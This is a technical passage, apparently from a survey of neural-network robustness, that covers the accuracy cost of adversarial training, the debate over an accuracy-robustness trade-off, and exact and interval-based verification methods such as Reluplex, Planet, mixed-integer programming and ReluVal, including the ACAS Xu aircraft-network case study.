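(CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but fall into 100 classes.) In all three cases the modified network scores slightly below the original, so the operator appears to have hidden adversarial examples from AutoAttack without removing them. The leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy any accepted attack has reached. Croce and colleagues invite others to submit adaptive attacks so that developers do not tune their defences to AutoAttack. The gain Amini and colleagues report on ImageNet, from 59.56% to 62.12%, was also measured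 with AutoAttack and deserves the same caution.

Progress has slowed, at least on this measure. Bunzel found no leaderboard model newer than 2024 when he compiled his study in July 2026. That may be due as much to declining interest in the benchmark as to a technical limit.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not the accuracy that ordinary training would have achieved. Bunzel calculated the loss in clean accuracy for 186 leaderboard models by comparing each with a published figure for an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The following table gives the average losses in percentage points.

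| Test setting | Models | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

About half of the 184 matches between adversarially trained and ordinarily trained models are approximate. For example, WideResNet-70-16 has no published accuracy for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, so Bunzel used the 95.34% accuracy of a smaller related model. The accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 depends most on such substitutes, and there are few exact matches for that dataset.

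The averages also mix old networks with new ones. The leading CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy is only about 1.7 points below the ordinary network's 95.34%, but this gap understates the loss from adversarial training, because the ordinary network did not have 300 million generated images to learn from. On CIFAR-100 the loss remains large even for the best networks. The ten most robust average 74.87% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary network reaches 96.08%.

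### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They constructed a distribution with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of input. One strong input, x1, equals y with probability p, for example 95%. Each of the many weak inputs is normally distributed with mean η · y and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

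When there are 10,000 weak inputs and η = 0.03, each one alone is nearly useless, but their average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak input by 2η against the true class, which reduces that figure to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only x1 is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

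No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy in this setting. If an attacker shifts the weak inputs of a class +1 example with x1 = +1, the result follows the same distribution as an unaltered class −1 example with x1 = +1. Any label that is correct for one is therefore wrong for the other. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

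The argument depends on classes that overlap once the attacker has moved the inputs. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image classes are too far apart for this. They found that the closest two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in L∞, whereas the usual attack budget is 0.031. Suppose a classifier assigns each input to the class of its nearest image in the dataset. Each dataset image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 0.21 from any other, and an attacker can change each distance by at most 0.031, which is too little to reverse their order. This classifier is therefore both accurate and robust on these images, and Yang and colleagues blame the observed loss of accuracy on training methods.

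Their classifier works only because it already has every image and its label, so the argument doesn't show that anyone could learn such a classifier from the training set alone. The distance between photographs in a data set is also a poor guide to the distance between classes, because 60,000 photographs are a sparse sample of all possible images. The altered images that Bartoldson's team mistook for another class lie within 0.031 of a photograph of the correct class. Where a change within the budget alters the label people give an image, no classifier can both agree with people and be robust.

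That limit affects too few images to account for the losses on CIFAR-100. The WideResNet-70-16 entries are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since more and better data raised clean accuracy by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6. The two may still conflict closer to the ceiling, but the networks trained so far seem limited mainly by data and method.

### Other budgets and other norms

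Adversarial training protects against the changes used in training, and the protection can end abruptly. After its single update, the two-input network is robust only up to a budget of 1.36. Mądry and colleagues found a similar limit on MNIST, where accuracy under PGD dropped sharply at budgets slightly above the 0.3 used in training. At budgets below 0.3, accuracy was at least as high as at 0.3.

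A network trained to resist changes under one norm can still be vulnerable to small changes under another. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only for L∞, held up well against L2 changes as large as 4.5. In 2018, Lukas Schott and colleagues tested it with a wider range of attacks and found it highly vulnerable to L2 and L0 changes. The network's thresholds on pixel values offer a plausible explanation. They block a change of 0.3 to a dark pixel, but changing nine pixels by 0.5 each has an L2 size of only 1.5 and can push all nine across a threshold. Thresholds also flatten the gradient, which would explain why PGD found so few L2 changes that fooled the network.

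There is little evidence for newer networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten CIFAR-10 networks lost 23.5 points on average in the worst case over several norms. It describes the ten as the top of the leaderboard, but none of those it lists exceeds 66.10%, so the average loss may not hold for the current leaders.

Training on changes that no Lp budget limits also gives narrow robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained ImageNet networks on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks were then robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks in new colours.

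## Exact proofs by constraint solving

When an attack fails on an image, a constraint solver can determine whether an adversarial example exists. The solver takes a list of equations and inequalities and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

The constraints describe the network, the inputs the budget allows and a margin of zero or less, so any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that no solution exists (a result called "unsat", for unsatisfiable), the network is robust within that budget around the original input.

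### Four cases for the two-input network

For the two-input network at ε = 1, the constraints are:

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2

h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2)

h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5

The last line means that the margin is zero or negative. Everything except the ReLUs is linear, and linear programming can solve large systems of linear constraints quickly. A ReLU also becomes linear once we know whether it is on, so that h = z and z ≥ 0, or off, so that h = 0 and z ≤ 0. Inside the square, both z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU can be on or off, which leaves four patterns to check.

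| Pattern | Part of the square | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | x1 ≤ −\|x2\| | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only h1 on | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
| Only h2 on | x2 ≤ −\|x1\| | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| Both on | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5, along the right-hand edge |

The smallest margin in the square is exactly 0.5, so the constraints have no solution and the network is robust at (0, 0).

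For any other budget, the smallest margin in the last three patterns is 2.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1.25. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer therefore has an L∞ size of exactly 1.25. A solver that returns only yes or no can find the same number by binary search. PGD has already found an adversarial example at a distance of 1.3, so the search first tests 0.65, then 0.975. After 11 queries, the remaining range is narrower than 0.001.

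Checking every activation pattern is infeasible for larger networks. With 300 unstable neurons, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, so a practical solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

### The first verifiers

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella built an early verifier for networks with smooth, S-shaped activation functions. They enclosed each curve between straight pieces and passed the resulting linear constraints to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical combination of constraints can hold. If the enclosure was safe, the network was too. If the solver found a counterexample that existed only in the enclosure, they tightened the enclosure and tried again. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) reports that the networks in that work had 6 neurons, and Pulina and Tacchella later handled networks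 with about 20.

In 2017 Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and two co-authors published DLV, which replaces the continuous region around an image with a finite set of points and checks them layer by layer with the SMT solver Z3. According to a later survey by Huang and colleagues, it ran on VGG16, a large ImageNet network. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Reluplex* (2017) that DLV's proofs depend on the finite set representing the whole region. In 2016 Osbert Bastani and colleagues had instead looked only at a region so small that every ReLU stays on or stays off, where a single linear program is enough.

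### Reluplex

Reluplex, which needs neither shortcut, extends the simplex method, the usual algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable, and some values may lie outside their allowed ranges. It moves one of these back into range, adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold, and repeats. If a variable is out of range and no adjustment of the others can bring it back, the constraints have no solution.

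Reluplex, introduced by Katz and colleagues, gives each ReLU two variables, its input z and its output h, and temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z). Once every variable is in range, Reluplex picks a pair where h ≠ ReLU(z) and repairs it, either by setting h to ReLU(z) or by setting z to h. The repair may push other variables out of range, and simplex then brings them back.

The following table traces one possible run on the two-input network at ε = 1.3, where adversarial examples exist.

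| Step | x1, x2 | z1, h1 | z2, h2 | h1 + h2 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | sum is below 2.5 |
| Raise h1 | 0, 0 | 0, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 2.5 | h1 ≠ ReLU(z1) |
| Raise z1 to h1 | 2.5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 0 | 2.5 | x1 is above 1.3 |
| Lower x1 | 1.3, 1.2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.1, 0 | 2.5 | h2 ≠ ReLU(z2) |
| Raise h2 to z2 | 1.3, 1.2 | 2.5, 2.4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 2.5 | h1 ≠ ReLU(z1) |
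| Raise h1 to z1 | 1.3, 1.2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | 2.6 | none |

The run ends at the adversarial example (1.3, 1.2), with a margin of −0.1, without splitting the problem into on and off cases. Reluplex could leave (0, 0), where PGD gets stuck, because Reluplex uses the constraints rather than the gradient.

At ε = 1 no counterexample exists, so repairs could go on forever. Reluplex therefore splits a ReLU into its two cases after repairing the same pair five times, a limit that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Suppose it splits the first ReLU. If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 is at most 2, so the sum cannot reach 2.5. If z1 ≥ 0, the second ReLU must also be split. The sum is then h1 when z2 ≤ 0 and 2x1 when z2 ≥ 0, and both are at most 2. The proof needs only three cases because z1 ≤ 0 covers two of the four activation patterns.

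The saving is much larger in bigger networks, because Reluplex also uses the equations to tighten the range of each variable. If the lower bound of some z becomes positive, that ReLU is on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the rest. If Reluplex reaches a contradiction after eight nested splits and the fifth had already caused it, Reluplex undoes the last three together without trying their other cases.

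### Proofs about an aircraft advisory system

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advisories originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which worried the developers because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. The developers trained 45 networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It computes a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

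Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the simulations could not rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points. Reluplex searched for violations of ten properties over continuous ranges of inputs. The hours in the table exclude queries that timed out.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
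| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
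| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | n/a |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
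| 10. Intruder far away, in a narrower range of situations: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 queries, found counterexamples for 36 and left 5 unresolved. It could not resolve property 7, which covers every angle and speed and all distances up to 60,760 feet. Property 1 alone required about 1.5 million splits, but its deepest chain of nested splits averaged only 47 splits, out of 300 ReLUs.

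A counterexample does not always reveal a defect in the network. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a defect, since the network's output on that input differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The same program can check robustness. Katz and colleagues took five inputs to one ACAS Xu network and tested whether any change within an L∞ budget could alter the advisory. For one input, the program proved that no such change existed at any budget they tried. The proof took 6 seconds at a budget of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. This tenfold increase in the budget multiplied the time by more than 2,000 because a wider range of inputs usually makes more ReLUs unstable.

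They also compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. Two of the four SMT solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three within a second but timed out whenever it had to split cases. All eight queries had solutions, so the test measured how fast each program finds a counterexample, not how fast it proves that none exists.

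### Planet and Marabou

Ehlers published a rival program, Planet, a few months after Reluplex. Planet makes the on-off choices with a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. As the solver sets more ReLUs on or off, a linear program checks whether any input is compatible with the choices so far.

The linear program also needs some description of the ReLUs that the solver has not yet fixed. If z lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0, Planet replaces h = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

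h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of h against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU. For l = −2 and u = 2, the third inequality is h ≤ (z + 2)/2. On the two-input network at ε = 1, this gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so the margin is at least −0.5, which doesn't prove robustness. If the solver turns the first ReLU off, however, the linear program gives a margin of at least 0.5, so Planet can discard both patterns in which that ReLU is off.

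Planet then records a rule, here "the first ReLU is on", so that it never tries those patterns again. In a larger network, a contradiction may involve only a few of the ReLUs fixed so far. Planet looks for a small set of choices that conflict, because a rule about three neurons excludes far more patterns than a rule about thirty. It also directly handles max-pooling, a layer type common in image networks that outputs the largest of several values, whereas Reluplex has to rewrite the maximum as ReLUs.

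*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) finds Planet's triangle approximation tighter than the one in Reluplex, but notes that Planet lacks a rule for choosing which ReLU to split next.

Katz and a larger team replaced Reluplex with Marabou in 2019. Marabou still repairs ReLU pairs, but it also accepts other piecewise-linear functions, uses the network's structure to compute tighter bounds, and can divide a query among many processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) does not list Marabou among the entrants, although the competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark.

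### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Optimisers such as Gurobi solve mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write each unstable ReLU as

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. For both neurons in the two-input network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the last two inequalities become h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2(1 − a). A neuron that stays on, or stays off, for every input within the budget does not need the variable a.

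The optimiser first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. Tjeng and colleagues point out that this relaxation is the same as Planet's triangle, so the lower bound on the margin is again −0.5. The optimiser then sets a1 = 0, which gives a bound of 0.5 and needs no further work, and a1 = 1, which still gives −0.5. It splits the a1 = 1 case on a2, and both halves give 0.5. The proof takes five linear programs.

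Looser bounds on z would make this slower. With bounds of −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2, the constraints would still be correct, but the relaxation would allow a margin as low as −8.5. Setting a1 = 0 would raise that minimum only to −3.5, so the optimiser would have to check all four patterns and solve seven linear programs.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore spend time on the bounds before the main solve. They start with interval arithmetic, which pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Only for neurons that might still be either on or off do they solve linear programs to get tighter bounds. They measured what each part of the method contributes on a small MNIST network at an L∞ budget of 0.1:

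| Version | Mean time per image | Mean cases explored |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs for every bound | 7.8 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds computed for all possible images, not just those within the budget | 58 s | 650 |
| Same number M as the bound on both sides, −M and M | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

If a neuron's input lies between −0.1 and 5, the last version treats it as if it could lie anywhere from −5 to 5. At z = 0, the triangle then allows an output of up to 2.5 instead of about 0.1. Several earlier mixed-integer verifiers worked this way. When Katz and colleagues tested Gurobi, they went further and used one very large constant for every ReLU, which probably partly explains why Gurobi performed poorly against Reluplex. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found the smallest adversarial perturbation 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, though they took Reluplex's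 times from another paper.

They then ran the verifier on the full MNIST test set. For five combinations of network and budget, it determined whether each of the 10,000 images had an adversarial example within the budget, which gave the true robust accuracy for the first time at these budgets. The table compares this accuracy with the accuracy under PGD and the best figure from earlier proofs.

| Network and training | L∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD | Exact accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy |
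|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarial | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

PGD came much closer to the true robust accuracy than the earlier proofs in every row, which supports Croce and colleagues' view that attacks usually come closer. But it overstated robust accuracy by less than one point at a budget of 0.1 and by almost ten points at 0.4.

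The number of unstable neurons mattered far more to the running time than the total number. These figures are averages over MNIST images at a budget of 0.1:

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
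| Two layers of 200 | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500 | certified, with a different bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

Verifying the network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as verifying the one with 48,064, and 16% of its test images were still unresolved after 20 minutes each. The small convolutional network took about 40 times as long to verify after adversarial training as after certified training. The difference is partly due to unstable neurons and partly to the bounds, which alone ruled out an average of 6.6 of the nine wrong digits on the certified version but only 3.1 on the adversarially trained one.

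### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such formulas in less than exponential time. The proof turns any formula into a network and a query that has a solution exactly when the formula does, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

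Each variable of the formula becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not r" becomes 1 − r. If a clause has the three terms q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

When all three terms are 0, y is 0. When at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs zero and y is 1. The network's output is the sum of the y values. For a formula with n clauses, the query is whether this sum can equal n.

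The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, however, and the construction has to exclude them. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause appears satisfied whatever the formula says. Katz and colleagues tried to prevent this by computing

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a tiny ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, which meets the requirement, so the step fails as printed. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer. A check that does work is to compute ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), the distance of x from 0.5, and require it to be 0.5. Only 0 and 1 pass.

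The verification problem is NP-complete because it is NP-hard and also in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample. Nobody knows of an equally short certificate for every robust network, and a proof of robustness may have to go through exponentially many cases.

This result concerns the worst case over all networks and queries, so it doesn't determine how long a particular trained network will take to verify. The networks in the reduction encode logic puzzles, and their inputs range from 0 to 1, which amounts to an L∞ budget of 0.5. A digit classifier at a budget of 0.1 may have few unstable neurons. The theorem is consistent with both the 3.5 seconds per image that Tjeng and colleagues report and their verifier's failure on many images for a network with only 500 ReLUs.

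### Attacks measured against the exact minimum

An exact solver can also measure how much larger an attack's perturbation is than the smallest one that would work. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons, which classified 97% of digits correctly. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they ran the Carlini and Wagner attack to find a perturbation that made the network output that digit. They then ran a binary search with Reluplex, starting from the size of that perturbation, to find the smallest possible size to within 0.001.

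Under the L∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches. In those 38, the attack's changes averaged 0.042, close to the true minimum's average of 0.038, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's change. In these cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and reached a worse local minimum. A small initial step towards the exact solution fixed this, but random steps hardly helped, so random restarts are not a reliable remedy.

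These findings are consistent with PGD's larger errors at a budget of 0.4. An attack that overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a tenth fails only on images where that distance is just below the budget, so it misses many when distances cluster there. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD missed far more often on images whose smallest adversarial perturbation was close to the budget.

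Carlini and colleagues repeated the searches on a second, adversarially trained network of the same size. Reluplex finished the search on both networks in 35 cases, and in these the average minimum distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can reduce these distances, so the training had made the network more robust rather than merely hiding its adversarial examples. The attack's changes were 11% to 12% larger than necessary on both networks, which is further evidence against gradient masking.

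The factor of 4.2 applies to the 35 cases that finished, which may not be typical. Over all 90 cases, adversarial training raised the average smallest known perturbation from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of about 3.3, though many of those perturbations may not be minimal. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training made the network less robust, by 12.8% on average. The network also had only 72 neurons, so these results are weak evidence about networks with millions.

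Exact minimum adversarial distances can also be used to measure how loose an incomplete verifier's bounds are. Tjeng and colleagues compared these distances with the lower bounds from several fast but incomplete verifiers on small MNIST networks. Under L∞, the best lower bound was less than half the true distance, so a network robust up to 0.1 would have had a guarantee below 0.05.

### The sizes that exact solvers can handle

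An exact proof covers one input, one perturbation budget and one fixed set of weights. It holds for the network as a mathematical function, but solvers use rounded arithmetic, which can introduce errors.

The largest network Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, their verifier timed out on only 0.31% of images. However, certified training had left this network with a clean accuracy of 27%, and its robust accuracy is between 22.4% and 22.7%. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, could not finish more than half of their L∞ searches on an ordinary network with 72 hidden neurons.

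The size of network that a solver can handle therefore depends on how the network was trained. For networks trained by ordinary or adversarial methods, Reluplex-style solvers could handle up to a few hundred neurons and mixed-integer solvers up to a few thousand. For example, Tjeng and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver on the adversarially trained convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs and settled about 97% of its test images at a budget of 0.1. Certified training raises the limit to tens of thousands of neurons or more, because it leaves few of them unstable.

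Mixed-integer programming is still used for small problems. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, uses it on smaller networks, with bounds from a faster method to reduce the number of unstable neurons. On larger networks, it relies on splitting guided by bounds from the same faster method. The leading networks on RobustBench have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters and are still far too large for any exact solver.

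## Proofs by interval arithmetic

Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic to prepare queries for a mixed-integer solver, but it can also verify robustness on its own. It gives a range containing the margin of every input within the perturbation limit, so the network is robust if the lower end of that range is positive.

### Passing a box through a network

The box of inputs that an L∞ budget allows has a centre μ and a radius r for each coordinate. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule for a linear layer with weights W and bias b:

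new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The centre goes through the layer like any other input. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, every input moves in the direction that raises the sum, as in the fast gradient sign method.

The ReLU step is simpler. A neuron's input lies between μ − r and μ + r, and applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range of its output. This works because the ReLU never decreases, so it also works for other increasing functions, such as tanh. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

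On the two-input network with ε = 1, the box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). All the first-layer weights are 1 or −1, so z1 and z2 both have centre 0 and radius 2. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, so each has centre 1 and radius 1. The margin, 2.5 − h1 − h2, has centre 0.5 and radius 2. Its lower bound is −1.5, which is too low to prove robustness, although the exact minimum is 0.5.

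Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of error by directly bounding the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score, instead of bounding each score and then subtracting. Suppose a neuron h lies between 0 and 2, and adds 3h to the correct score and 2h to a wrong one. The correct score then lies between 0 and 6 and the wrong one between 0 and 4, so subtracting these bounds allows a margin as low as −4. Merging the subtraction into the last layer gives a margin of h, which cannot be negative.

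### Sound but loose

The proof of soundness has two steps. First, if one box lies inside another, every layer maps the inner box to a box inside the outer box's output. Second, when a box contains only a single point x, every radius is zero and the rules reduce to running the network on x. Each point of the input box is itself a box of radius zero, so the network's output at that point must lie inside the final interval. *TorchLean* (2026) contains a version of this proof checked by the proof assistant Lean.

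The argument assumes exact arithmetic. A computer that rounds 0.00000001 to zero and then multiplies by a weight of 1,000 introduces an error of 0.00001, which could leave the true output outside the interval. A verifier can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

The bound is loose because the rules treat neurons as independent even when they share inputs. On the two-input network, h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1). No input produces both values, but interval arithmetic adds them. The same problem, known as the dependency problem, gives x − x the interval [−1, 1] when x lies in [0, 1].

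For a general budget ε, the lower bound on this network's margin is 2.5 − 4ε. Interval arithmetic therefore proves robustness only for ε below 0.625, half the true limit of 1.25. In deeper networks each layer can loosen the bounds further, and Gowal and colleagues found that they are often weak unless the network has been trained to suit them.

### Cutting the input into pieces

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, so a verifier can cut the input box into pieces and prove each one separately. Take a horizontal strip of the square in which x2 lies between a and a + w. Then z1 is at most 1 + a + w and z2 is at most 1 − a, so h1 + h2 is at most 2 + w, and

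m ≥ 0.5 − w.

The position of the strip cancels out. Four strips of width 0.5 give a bound of exactly zero, which is too low to prove the network robust. Using eight strips of width 0.25 raises the bound to 0.25, which is enough.

Vertical strips would not have worked. The strip that touches the right-hand edge contains x1 = 1 with every value of x2, so its bound stays at −1.5 however thin the strip is. The choice of input to cut can therefore determine whether the proof succeeds.

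Splitting the range of every input into small enough pieces makes the output bounds as tight as needed. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) shows that with N equal pieces per input, the excess width of the output interval is at most 2L · w/N, where w is the width of the input box and L limits how fast the output interval widens with the input. The formula as printed combines only N boxes, along the diagonal of the region, but covering the whole region takes Nᵈ boxes for d inputs. With eight pieces per input, that is 64 boxes for two inputs and 32,768 for five. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image produces about 10²³⁶ boxes.

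Splitting the ranges of only a few pixels barely tightens the bounds either. If a first-layer neuron gives all 784 pixels weights of equal size, halving the range of one pixel reduces the radius of the neuron's interval by about 0.06%.

### ReluVal

Wang and colleagues' verifier ReluVal relies on input splitting. For each box of inputs, it computes an interval for the output and stops if the interval proves the property. Otherwise it tests a point inside the box, by default the midpoint. If that point violates the property, ReluVal reports it as a counterexample. If not, ReluVal cuts the box in two and repeats these steps on each half.

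To reduce the dependency problem, ReluVal stores each neuron's bounds where it can as linear expressions in the network's inputs, called symbolic intervals. A ReLU that is on throughout the box passes its expressions on unchanged, and one that is off throughout the box outputs zero. For an unstable neuron, ReluVal normally replaces the expressions with a numeric interval from 0 to the neuron's largest possible input.

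Symbolic intervals give a tighter bound than plain ones where x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. Both ReLUs are active in this part of the square, and each outputs at most 1.5, so plain intervals give a margin of at least −0.5. With symbolic intervals, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 add up to 2x1, which gives the exact minimum margin of 0.5. On the full square both neurons are unstable, so symbolic intervals give −1.5, no better than plain ones.

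ReluVal chooses which input interval to cut by estimating how much each input influences the output. A ReLU has slope 0 when off, 1 when on, and anything from 0 to 1 when unstable. Passing these ranges backwards through the network gives a range for the output's slope with respect to each input. ReluVal multiplies the steepest possible slope for each input by the width of its interval, then cuts the interval with the largest result.

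This rule picks the wrong input to cut on the two-input network. The margin's slope lies between −2 and 0 for x1 and between −1 and 1 for x2, so the rule picks x1, but cutting x1 doesn't improve the bound. The same slopes show that the margin never rises as x1 increases, so ReluVal can replace the whole range of x1 with its two endpoints. At x1 = −1 both ReLUs are off and the margin is 2.5. At x1 = 1 both are on, and the symbolic expressions give 2.5 − (1 + x2) − (1 − x2) = 0.5. These two calculations prove the same result as the eight strips did.

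### Speed on the aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu networks suit this approach because they have only five inputs. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents Neurify, the next verifier from the group behind ReluVal. The following table compares ReluVal, Reluplex and Neurify on some of the ten properties from the previous section. Times are in seconds, and "over" marks totals that include Reluplex timeouts.

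| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 3 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 7 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | 564 |
| 10 | 23,683 | 11 | 1.2 |
| All ten | over 1,129,000 | 176,500 | 19,100 |

Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex, but the ratio varied from about 1 for property 2 to 4,729 for property 6. In total time, ReluVal was at least six times as fast. Some of the speed-up probably comes from hardware, since ReluVal can divide its boxes among processor cores. Huang and colleagues also note this advantage over constraint solving. ReluVal settled property 7, which Reluplex had left open, in under three hours.

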